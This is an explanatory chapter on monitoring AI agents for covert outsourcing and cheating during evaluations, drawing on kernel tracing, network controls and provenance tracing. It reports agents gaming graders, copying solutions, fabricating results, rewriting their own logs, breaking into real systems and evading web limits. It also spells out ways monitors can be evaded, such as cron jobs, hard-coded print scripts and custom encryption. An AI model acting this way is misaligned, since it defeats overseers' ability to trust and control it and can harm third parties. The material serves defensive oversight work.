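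A second judge's flag can make the evidence of cheating much stronger, provided the two judges make their mistakes independently. If 1% of runs involve cheating and both judges have the error rates in this example, the chance that a flagged run involved cheating rises from 15% when one judge flags it to 77% when both do. Assuming independence is risky, because judges in *EvilGenie* missed the same faulty problem.

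People can share these blind spots when they rely on the judges to find the evidence. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

Before accusing an agent, a reviewer should read the messages that the judge cited and trace how the agent got its answer. Suppose the judge flags a run of the chessboard task because the agent started the constraint solver. If the solver printed 14,200 and the agent then submitted it without doing any other work, the accusation is well founded. If the agent's own search program had already printed 14,200, the agent broke the rule by running the solver but didn't get its answer from it. If a script printed the number without showing how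 it got it, the reviewer can't tell from the transcript where the number came from, and needs a record of what the script did on the machine.

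## Recording processes and system calls

The operating system can supply that record, because a script can't reach anything outside its own memory without the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor enforces this by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where instructions that control the disk or the network card don't work, and the kernel in an unrestricted one. To open a file, a program puts its request in an agreed form and executes an instruction that switches the processor to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program may open the file, opens it if so, and switches back. A program starts another program or connects to a server in the same way. Each such request is a system call, which *syscalls(2)*, a page of the Linux manual, defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

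Pure calculation needs no system calls. A search program for the chessboard task could place and remove queens for hours without making one, although it would need several to load its code and print the result. A record of system calls therefore covers what a program exchanged with the rest of the machine, but not what it computed in between.

### The calls that matter

Linux has hundreds of system calls, but an overseer looking for covert outsourcing needs only a few of them.

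| Call | What the kernel can record | What it could show in the chessboard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program start (`execve`) | The program's path and arguments | The banned solver starting, even from inside a script |
| File open (`openat`) | The file's path, and whether the opening succeeded | A script opening the leftover results file |
| Connect (`connect`) | The other machine's address | A connection to an AI company's service |
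| Send and receive (`sendmsg`, `recvmsg` and similar) | The time and amount of data, which is usually encrypted | A question going out to a model and a reply coming back |

The kernel can also record when one process (a running program) creates another. An overseer can use these records to build a tree that links the agent to every program it started, directly or through a script.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared a record of system calls with the agent's transcript. In its demonstration, the transcript contained one successful call to a script that supposedly refreshed a cache, but the system calls showed a file-transfer program opening the user's private key and connecting to an outside server. In an ordinary run, a few lines of code that looked up seven paper titles appeared as one action in the transcript and as 35 connections in the system record.

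They also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the tests. In 6, the agent had read the grading test files in at least one run. In 2, it had run the benchmark's own solution script instead of computing the result. All of these cases involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could not be detected from the test scores, and whether they broke a rule depends on the task's instructions.

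A complete record helps only if the overseer knows what to look for in it. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues wrote rules that raise an alert when, for example, a program reads secret keys, changes files outside the agent's working folder or contacts an unlisted site. The rules caught 14 of 18 attacks and raised no false alarms in 32 runs without an attack. The four missed attacks all changed a Git setting inside the working folder, where the rules allow changes. The same rules would miss a leftover results file in that folder, so the overseer would need a rule that names the file.

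### Recording from inside the kernel

Many recent monitors use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. *eBPF Documentation* explains that a developer writes a program and attaches it to an event, such as a particular system call. Before the kernel accepts the program, a verifier checks that it will always finish and won't read memory it shouldn't. The kernel then runs the program every time the event occurs, and the program passes what it records to an ordinary application. The verifier doesn't check that the program records the right things.

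A harness normally writes one entry per tool call, but an eBPF monitor can record every program start and file opening that follows from that call. Linux normally lets only privileged processes load eBPF programs, so an agent running as an ordinary user can't interfere with the monitor. Harness logs are often easier to alter. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding tools with their permission checks switched off. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because a filter rejected the form of the command.

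In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that keeps its log outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't reach it. The harness compares the files in the working folder before and after every tool call, and makes the agent state a type of action and a reason for each command. On tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, the log revealed 44 of 49 cheating runs. But the agents' own stated reasons revealed the cheating in all 44, while the file comparison contradicted the stated type of action in just three. The comparison would also miss an agent that reads a leftover answer, because reading a file doesn't change it.

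An independent log also helps check the transcript. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes wrappers that capture tool calls separately from the agent's own account of its steps. An entry in only one of the two records points to a hidden or invented action. An overseer could also compare the transcript with kernel records, since a spoofed command would have no matching program start.

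### AgentSight: linking model replies to system events

A kernel log can contain thousands of events with nothing to explain them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to connect these events to what the model had just written. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It copies the agent's messages to and from the model. Programs often leave encryption to a shared library such as OpenSSL, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's sending and receiving functions. It gets the text just before encryption on the way out and just after decryption on the way in.
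2. It records system events such as program starts, file openings and connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
3. It links events to replies using three clues. The process should belong to the agent's family, the event should follow the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and file names, web addresses or commands in the reply should match those in the system call.
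4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and reports how confident it is.

Suppose the model's reply contains the command `python3 count.py`, and 80 milliseconds later a descendant of the agent's process starts Python with that file name. The timing, ancestry and file name all match, so the reply probably led to the new process.

An unencrypted copy of a request would show which model the agent called and what it asked for, which could help an overseer catch misuse like that of the scoring key in PostTrainBench. The monitor can make this copy only if the calling program uses an encryption library that the monitor has attached to. A program with its own built-in encryption code would need separate treatment.

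The evidence for AgentSight's accuracy is thin. Zheng and colleagues present three case studies, which don't show how often the tool links an event to the wrong reply. In the most relevant one, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The other two involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that interfered with each other's work.

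### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the agent's processes

An agent could avoid AgentSight's filter by getting an unrelated process to do the work. It might write a job file that makes cron, the Linux scheduler, run the banned solver an hour later and save the output. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and the solver would run far outside the time window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this kind of delay. It also copies the model traffic before encryption, but it gives each new interaction with the model a numbered label and stores the labels in the kernel. A process that the agent starts inherits the label. So does any file that a labelled process writes, and any process that later opens or runs that file. Labels also pass through network connections. In the cron example, the label would pass from the job file to cron's process, then to the solver, then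 to the solver's output. The overseer could trace the solver run back to the exchange in which the model asked for it.

Labels could easily spread to everything, so Bao and colleagues restrict how they spread. A new, independent prompt starts a new label, and the tool records a link to the old one instead of merging the two. Other rules stop an old label from replacing a newer one and stop labels from crossing between sessions. The tool still logs the transfers it blocks.

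Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. One used cron to open a connection to an attacker long after the agent had scheduled the job. In the other, one session planted an instruction in a notes file, and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to their source. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a real connection, so an overseer shouldn't treat a label alone as proof.

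*AgentLoupe* reports how much each tool slowed Claude Code on three tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe with labels not spreading | AgentLoupe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studying a code project | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

A monitor can't make a program faster, so the negative figure must come from ordinary variation between runs. Differences of a percentage point or two therefore mean little. Even an 8% slowdown is acceptable in an evaluation. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, although their test could have detected only large effects.

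*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler labelling tool that follows processes and files but doesn't read the model traffic. The tool slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 runs of each version on each of two machines, including a step where an unrelated process read a file the agent had renamed. These runs show that the tool gives repeatable results, but they all used the same prepared script, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on real agents' work.

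### Reading an event log

Here is an invented log from the chessboard task. The transcript shows one tool call, `python3 count.py`, and its output, 14200.

| Line | Seconds | Process | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 310, the harness's shell | Starts `python3 count.py` as process 311 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 311 | Opens `count.py` for reading |
| 3 | 0.05 | 311 | Tries to open `old_results.txt`, which doesn't exist |
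| 4 | 0.06 | 311 | Opens `/tmp/board.txt` for writing |
| 5 | 0.08 | 311 | Starts `/opt/solver/solve /tmp/board.txt` as process 312 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 312 | Opens `/tmp/board.txt` for reading |
| 7 | 2.30 | 312 | Opens `/tmp/out.txt` for writing |
| 8 | 2.31 | 312 | Exits after using 2.2 seconds of processor time |
| 9 | 2.32 | 311 | Opens `/tmp/out.txt` for reading |
| 10 | 2.33 | 311 | Writes six bytes to its output |
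| 11 | 2.34 | 311 | Exits after using 0.05 seconds of processor time |

Lines 1 and 2 match the transcript and are benign. In line 3, the script looks for an earlier run's results and doesn't find them, which is at most an attempt to reuse them. Some monitors, such as Agent-Warden, would omit line 3 because they track only operations that succeed.

Lines 4 to 6 show the script writing a file and starting the banned solver with that file as its input, which breaks the rule regardless of what happened next. An overseer who searched only for the solver's usual path would miss a copy the agent had renamed, so it is safer to check the hash of the program's file as well.

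Lines 7 to 10 suggest that the script used the solver's answer. The solver wrote a file, the script opened it straight afterwards, and the script then printed six bytes, the length of "14200" plus a newline. The log doesn't contain the text of either file, so this is still an inference. Line 11 makes it much stronger, because a plain search would have to go through hundreds of thousands of partly filled boards, and a Python script couldn't do that in 0.05 seconds.

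The overseer should also check the log from before this tool call, in case the agent's own program had already found the answer.

### Comparing claimed work with processor time

The processor times in lines 8 and 11 come from a different kind of record, which Linux keeps whether or not anyone traces system calls. Linux can put all of an agent's processes into a control group and count their total processor time. The file `cpu.stat` reports this total in microseconds, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. Red Hat's *3.3. cpuacct*, which describes an older version of the feature, says that the total includes child groups.

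Suppose an agent reports running an exhaustive search that kept eight processor cores busy for three hours. That would take 24 core-hours, or 86,400 seconds of processor time. If the group's total processor time rose by only 90 seconds, the search didn't happen on that machine as described.

Low total processor time isn't suspicious without a specific claim to compare it with. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured coding agents on 144 runs of software tasks. The agents used an average of 13.2% of one core with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% with GLM-4.7-Flash, with short bursts during tool calls. For a run of average length, that is less than a minute of processor time. Agents spend much of their working time waiting for the model, which often runs on another machine. Three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions,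 so an overseer can't expect honest runs to use a fixed amount of processor time.

NVIDIA's driver can keep usage records for each process that runs on a GPU. According to NVIDIA's *4.5. Accounting Statistics*, this doesn't slow the GPU but is off by default, so an evaluator has to turn it on. The driver stores a limited number of records, and records of new processes overwrite older ones, according to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*. An agent that starts many short jobs could overwrite the record that matters, so the evaluator should save the records during the run.

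Records of processor and GPU time could expose an agent that claims six hours of training when the GPU worked for ten minutes. They would be less useful against Kimi K2.5, which did try to train its model before submitting a ready-made one. An agent could also run a pointless loop to use up the expected time. These records can therefore disprove a claim about how much computation took place, but a matching total doesn't show that the computation produced the answer.

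### What system records miss

If the rules allow Python, an agent can hide a forbidden method inside a Python script. It could paste the solver's source code into `count.py`, and the log would show Python starting, opening the script, printing a number and exiting, just as it would for an honest search. The overseer would have to read the script, so the monitor should save a copy of every script that an interpreter opens. Code typed on the command line appears in the log among Python's start-up arguments, but code that another program feeds to Python may not appear at all. Loading the solver as an installed package is easier to detect, because Python has to open the package's files.

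Opening a file is also weak evidence that an agent used it. A command that searches a folder for a word may open every file in it, including the leftover results, and print none of their contents, so the overseer has to check what the command returned.

Some monitors miss certain operations. Cui and colleagues note that Agent-Warden can't detect a program reading a file that it has mapped into its own memory, or reads made through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface. A log of file openings should still record the mapped file, because the program has to open it first. All of these tools depend on a trustworthy kernel, so an agent that took control of the kernel could tamper with the record. None of them records events on other machines, so a model running elsewhere appears only as a connection. Evaluators can restrict connections to a list of approved sites.

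When an agent recalls an answer from training, the monitor records only an ordinary request to the model and an ordinary reply. The absence of forbidden events therefore can't show that the agent worked out the answer.

Labels can spread too widely, because nearly everything an agent does passes through the harness. Suppose an overseer labels the leftover results file, and the agent opens it once while listing what is in the folder. If the label spreads to the harness, every program the agent later starts and every file it later writes will carry the label, including a legitimate search program. Agent-Warden makes this worse by passing a finished process's label to its parent, even if the parent didn't use the process's output. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but an agent may read the answer under one prompt and submit it under another.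 The overseer would then have only a link between the two labels, and would have to compare the contents of the file and the submitted answer to find out whether the answer came from the file.

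## Restricting and recording network access

An evaluator can control which outside machines an agent contacts, because the sandbox connects to them only through a network the evaluator sets up. The options range from no connection to open access that someone reviews afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | Outside work it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Which connections the agent tried to make | Anything from another machine, except through the model's own service |
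| Allowlist of domains | Which sites the agent contacted, how much data it exchanged, and which other sites it tried to reach | Anything from unlisted sites |
| Proxy that inspects requests | The same, plus the pages requested, the text sent and the replies | Anything its rules recognise, even on a permitted site |
| Open access with later review | Whatever the logs kept | Nothing |

None of these stops an agent from recalling an answer, reading a leftover file or running a forbidden program already on the machine.

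### No network

Even an offline sandbox needs some link to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. If the harness sits outside the sandbox, it can call the model and pass commands in, so the sandbox needs no connection of its own. If the agent's software runs inside, the sandbox needs one connection, to the model's API (the interface through which programs call the model). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that hacking tests allow only this connection by default, and that evaluators keep the access keys outside the sandbox.

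In PostTrainBench, agents held a key to OpenAI's service, and one used it to call GPT-4o mini. If a proxy outside the agent's environment had held the key instead and added it only to requests for the grading model, that call would have failed.

An agent can also get an answer through its connection to the model. Some AI companies offer web search that runs on their own servers, so an agent could read the sequence website's entry for 14,200 without its sandbox contacting that site. The same service may also offer other models. An evaluator who wants an offline test has to switch off these features too, or check every request for them.

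Failed connections are still worth recording. In an offline chessboard run, an attempt to reach the sequence website would show that the agent tried to look up the answer.

### Allowlists

An allowlist lets the sandbox contact named domains and blocks all others. CAISI chose between an allowlist and full isolation by looking at what its agents had used the internet for. The most common use was installing software packages. On hacking tasks, agents also read documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages, and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorizations. CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. In its hacking evaluations, it allows package installation and access to specific domains.

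Encryption hides the contents of most connections, but a network log can usually still record the site's name and the number of bytes sent each way. The byte count helps to spot large downloads. Qwen3-1.7B, the finished model that Kimi K2.5 submitted in PostTrainBench, has about 1.7 billion weights, which take up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, so downloading it is hard to miss. A small byte count can't rule out a copied answer, because an answer such as the number 14,200 takes five bytes and would fit unnoticed into any web page.

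A permitted site can also supply forbidden work. If the chessboard sandbox allows package installation, the agent could install a constraint solver other than the one the evaluator banned. The log would show only a connection to the package site, which an honest agent might also contact. In CAISI's SWE-bench runs, o3 found a bug's fix by installing the newest release of the library. An evaluator could prevent that by serving packages from a copy of the package site frozen at the date of the bug report.

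Whether a lookup counts as outsourcing depends on the task. Some cryptography puzzles require the factors of a very large number, and the FactorDB database may already have them. CAISI counts looking them up as a legitimate use of the internet, because the agent still has to work out why it needs the factors and what to do with them. If the task were to write a factoring program, the same lookup would be outsourcing.

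An allowlist also blocks copies of the answers that are not yet on any blocklist. Cursor describes an agent that found a mirror of SWE-bench containing the hidden tests and the human-written fix. An allowlist would have blocked the mirror unless it was on a permitted domain.

### Proxies that read the traffic

A proxy is a server that passes requests between the sandbox and the internet. To read encrypted traffic, the evaluator sets up the sandbox's programs to accept the proxy's security certificate in place of each website's own. The proxy then decrypts each request, records it, checks it against the evaluator's rules, encrypts it again and sends it on. It handles replies the same way.

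A proxy gives the overseer much finer control than an allowlist. It can let an agent download one version of a library but not a later one, or read a site without uploading anything to it. On the chessboard task, the proxy would record the name of any solver package the agent requested, or any question the agent sent to another model.

Programs that insist on a website's original certificate will refuse to connect through such a proxy. This breaks some legitimate software, but it also stops a program from avoiding inspection by using its own encryption code, a method that can evade monitors that copy messages on the host before encryption. An agent could still scramble its text before sending it. The proxy would then record an unreadable message, which would be a good reason to examine the run.

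### Connecting and obtaining

With open access, the evaluator lets the agent use the internet and checks for copied answers afterward. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this on two benchmarks. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a set of 132 changes to real software projects, a scanner searches each transcript for predefined signs of copying. An attempt scores zero if the agent opened the original programmers' proposed change or downloaded their solution. If a passing attempt shows a less certain sign, such as a download from a mirror of the project, an LLM judge reviews it.

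On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a judge reads every passing attempt, along with the tests and the reference solution. Its prompt tells it to judge "what the agent obtained, not where it connected". Three requests show the difference:

- **Documentation.** The agent reads a library's manual and then writes a correct program. This passes, because the network supplied knowledge that the agent needed to work out the answer.
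- **A reference solution.** The agent downloads the benchmark's own solution. This fails even if the agent rewrites the solution in its own words or does real work as well.
- **A failed download.** The agent asks for the solution and gets a "page not found" error. It has obtained nothing, so the judge has to check whether it then solved the task itself or found the answer elsewhere.

All three requests could go to the same code-hosting site, so a log of destinations would show the same name for each. The number of bytes transferred might distinguish the failed download from the other two, but a reviewer would need to see the contents to tell the manual from the solution.

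The rule is more lenient than the one in *Every Model Cheats*, which counts failed searches as violations, but stricter in other ways. An agent that calculated 14,200 could fail if it then looked the number up to check it, because it retrieved the graded value. The prompt also lists "reproducing a graded value it never computed" as cheating, which could cover an answer remembered from training. The judge also has to use some discretion, because some tasks ask the agent to reproduce or measure something public, and reading it may be the intended work.

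Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, used the same guidance to judge 2,300 passing attempts on an older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The judge flagged 17, but the agent had fetched an answer from outside in only four of them. In three of those four, the agent downloaded the source code of the OCaml programming language and copied its one-line fix for the bug in the task.

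In the fourth case, one model proposed several commands at each step and a second model chose among them. The second model picked a command meant to reach the benchmark's code on GitHub, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing commands that led to the reference solution. An overseer who reviewed only the first model's proposals would not have seen why the agent took that route.

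Four cases in 2,300 is a low rate, about 0.2%. But the count comes from a single LLM judge, and the models doing the tasks were weaker than the best available.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

A network restriction only works if the evaluator has set it up correctly. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed.

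These were cases of unauthorised access, not covert outsourcing. The models did the hacking themselves, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal it. The cases are still useful evidence about monitoring, because an agent that secretly fetched an answer through the same open connection could also have gone unnoticed.

Spot checks would probably have missed them. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Network logs would have been more useful, since any outside connection from a supposedly offline sandbox is a warning sign. In one run, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

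Reviewers could have misread even those logs. In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, so someone checking only site names might have thought the traffic was going to the intended target. The IP address would have shown that it was leaving the test network.

The first review also missed a set of runs with internet access, which the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from non-hacking evaluations, reinforcement learning and sub-agents. A first scan looked for web addresses and public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan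 flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring, but a search of transcripts can miss a connection that a script made without printing the address. A log kept at the sandbox's network boundary would record it.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind reads a model's chain of thought after the run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught two of the three main incidents but missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site for Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

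Overseers looking for outsourcing could have the same problem if a model reasons that the rules allow a forbidden lookup, which is how models often explained their prohibited actions to AISI. Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a possible remedy. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of individual tool calls without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor might therefore do better if it read the tool outputs before the model's explanation.

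According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 also mistook genuine security certificates on its connections for evidence of a simulation, because it didn't recognise their issuers. A proxy that reads encrypted traffic replaces websites' certificates with its own, so it would give a model a real reason to suspect that it was in a test.

### Blocking and checking

In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reported in September that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, although a monitor built in response to known incidents may do less well on new ones. For reinforcement learning, Anthropic modified the classifier so that it would not teach models to evade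 monitoring.

Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm the network settings before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also check that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't finish a task in the intended way often looks for another. At AISI, a model in an accidentally unsolvable test set off a security alert by trying to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside.

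Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence only describes the environment and doesn't forbid anything. If it is false, the model may treat the websites it can reach as part of the test. An agent that found a working connection and looked up 14,200 would arguably have broken no rule.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further problems with Claude's actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and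 considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Most of this wasn't outsourcing either, but an agent could use shortened links to outsource its work. A short link has the shortening service's address and redirects to another page, so a filter that checks only the address the agent requested could let the request through. The filter has to check every redirect as well. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

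### The cost of testing offline

People who use coding agents usually let them read documentation and install software, so an agent may do better in normal use than in an offline test. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring a model's maximum capabilities. This matters especially in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low offline score could make a model seem safer than it is. But an open connection can also do the most harm in those tests, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

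When a score falls after an evaluator cuts off the web, some of the loss may come from missing documentation instead of missing answers. That could explain part of the 14-point fall Jain measured for Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator could estimate how much by adding a third condition, in which the agent is offline but has saved copies of the relevant manuals and packages. For example, if the agent solved 80% of tasks with the open web, 66% offline and 74% offline with the saved material, the manuals and packages would account for 8 of the 14 lost points. The other 6 could come from losing access to answers the agent had copied or to useful pages the evaluator didn't save, and only a review of the open-web transcripts could separate the two.

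Scores are also hard to compare if evaluators use different network settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading the transcripts those evaluators had published. It now recommends that benchmark developers state whether agents should have internet access.

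## Tracing where each part of an answer came from

Network and system logs can show that an agent obtained something it shouldn't have, but not which parts of its answer came from it. An agent may calculate most of a report honestly and copy a single figure. To find that figure, an overseer needs the answer's provenance, the record of the inputs, programs and steps that produced it.

### Provenance graphs

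A provenance graph is a diagram of how something came to exist. PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard format for recording this information. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its main parts. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a program file or a chart. An activity, such as running a program, happens over time, using existing entities and generating new ones. An agent, in PROV's sense, is any person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. A "derived from" link connects an entity to an earlier one that at least partly determined it.

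In the primer's example, a blogger suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance record links the chart to figures grouped by region, and those figures to a government dataset and a list of regions. It also lists Derek, an employee of a chart company, as responsible for grouping the figures and drawing the chart. The blogger can go back through the steps and look for the one that introduced the mistake.

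An overseer can trace an AI agent's work in the same way. Suppose an overseer gives an agent `orders.csv`, a file of a company's orders, and asks for the average delivery time in the northern region. The company's annual report contains the figure, but the rules forbid looking it up. There are 300 northern orders, which took 1,419 days in total, so the answer is 4.73 days. The graph of an honest run might look like this:

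| Entity | Activity that generated it | Entities that the activity used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `answer.txt`, containing 4.73 | Running `average.py` | `average.py` and `north.csv` |
| `north.csv`, the 300 northern orders | Running `filter.py` | `filter.py` and `orders.csv` |
| `average.py` and `filter.py` | Writing the code | The task's instructions |
| `orders.csv` | Preparing the task | The company's records |

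The table's rows go back in time from top to bottom, as do the arrows in a PROV diagram. The AI agent is responsible for the first three activities and the overseer for the last. If the agent had copied the figure instead, `answer.txt` would have a "derived from" link to the annual report. If it had asked another model to write `average.py`, the graph would name that model as responsible for the code. PROV also has a link for delegation, which the primer uses to record that Derek acted on behalf of his employer.

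Even when a record shows that an activity used a file, the answer may not derive from that file. The order of events can rule out some sources. Gil and Miles point out that an activity can generate one entity partway through and use another later, so if the agent opened a report only after it had written `answer.txt`, the report can't be the source of the answer.

AgentLoupe's kernel-level labels can supply many of the "used" and "generated" links automatically, although they can't prove derivation either. PROV is only a format and doesn't ensure that the entries are true. If the AI agent writes its own provenance record, it can leave out the annual report, so the overseer needs records that the agent can't alter, ideally signed ones.

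### Searching a log for each value

A full graph takes a lot of recording. Sediqin and colleagues use a simpler method that works on the logs a benchmark already saves. They tested it on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. A script compares the agent's output on each task with an expert's answer.

The method uses the expert's answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the values in the output that count as the answer. It then searches for each value in three places: the output of commands the agent ran, the inputs it read or received in its prompt, and the text it typed by hand into files and commands. Each value gets one of four labels. The figure of 4.73 days could get any of them:

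| Label | What happened in the delivery task |
| --- | --- |
| Derived | `average.py` ran and printed 4.73 |
| Given | The prompt, or a file the agent read, already contained 4.73 |
| Typed | The agent wrote 4.73 into `answer.txt` by hand, and no output or input contained it |
| Ungrounded | `answer.txt` contains 4.73, but the number appears in none of the three places |

An agent can produce an ungrounded value honestly. For example, if `average.py` saved its result to `answer.txt` without printing it, the number would appear in the file but not in the log. The method therefore sends unclear values to an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, which reads the prompt, the agent's messages and its code.

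The judge also considers whether the task required the agent to compute the value. If the overseer had asked only for a rough guess at the delivery time, typing a number would be reasonable, and the judge should clear the agent. A run counts as "gamed" only if at least two of three votes go against the agent. The software also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying, but an admission alone is never enough. The run must also contain a correct value that the agent neither computed nor read.

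The method checks large tables less thoroughly. Programs rarely print every number in a table, so the method clears the whole file if a program produced it. An agent could therefore hide a few copied numbers in a table that its own program wrote.

### How often the search found no computation

Sediqin and colleagues ran five models once on each task. The results cover the 97 tasks whose grading scripts they could rerun on the saved output.

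| Model | Runs flagged, out of 97 | Recorded passes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10.3%) | 1 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14.4%) | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (25.8%) | 3 of 16 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39.2%) | 6 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (50.5%) | 10 of 21 |

The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few passes. Gemini's rate is much less certain because 28 of its runs left nothing the method could trace. If all 28 were gamed, its rate would be 54.6%.

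Many of the flagged runs had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 22 flags among 38 failed runs. A run can contain correct values with no apparent source and still get something else wrong.

People checked all 63 flags for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol and upheld every one. In 55 cases, the agent had entered a required result directly, with no calculation or source anywhere in the run. In five, it had copied a value from the prompt that it was supposed to compute. The other three flags were based on the agent's own admission. In one of those, Sonnet couldn't run the simulation engine that the task required, so it made up results to resemble the engine's output.

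The hand checks are good evidence that the flags correctly describe the logs. But the agent could have recalled the 55 values from memory or calculated them without writing down the steps, so an overseer looking for covert outsourcing should also check the system and network records for those runs.

The share of runs that the method flagged varied just as widely among newer models. It was 6.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 13.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 43.3% for Grok 4.7.

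On Terminal-Bench, the rates were only 4.5% to 12.1%, but many of its tasks ask for code, which contains few answer values to trace. The low rates therefore don't show that agents were more honest there. The method would probably also miss most of the copied bug fixes that other audits found on SWE-Bench Pro, because a bug fix is rarely a number that someone can search for.

### Answers that pass through a program

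The hand checks covered only flagged runs, so they couldn't measure how much the method misses. To measure that, Sediqin and colleagues inserted the correct answer into runs the method had cleared. The method caught 36 of 38 cases where the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where they had a program write the value.

The delivery task shows why. An honest agent's script might end with `print(1419 / 300)`, while a dishonest agent's might contain only `print(4.73)`. Both print 4.73, and the search labels both values as derived because it checks what a program printed and not how the program got it. The judge is told that printing a fixed number isn't the same as computing it, but it sees only the values that the search leaves unclear, and those usually don't include values in a program's output.

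An agent can therefore avoid detection with one line of code. It might do so by accident, because agents often use short scripts to write their results to a file. The flag rates probably understate how often agents submitted values they hadn't computed.

An overseer can catch the one-line script by running it again on altered data. Changing one northern order from 3 days to 33 would raise the total by 30 days and the average from 4.73 to 4.83. A script that calculates the average would print 4.83, but the one-line script would still print 4.73. This test works only if the overseer has saved the script and the task has inputs that can change. The chessboard task, for instance, would need a script that accepts other board sizes.

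An overseer can't tell who wrote a script by running it again, or tell from a "derived" label whether the rules allowed the program that printed the value. If the agent ran the banned solver on the chessboard task and the solver printed 14200, the search would find the number in a command's output and label it derived. The same might happen if the agent used a command to display a web page containing the answer. The overseer has to use the label together with a list of the programs and sources that the task permits.

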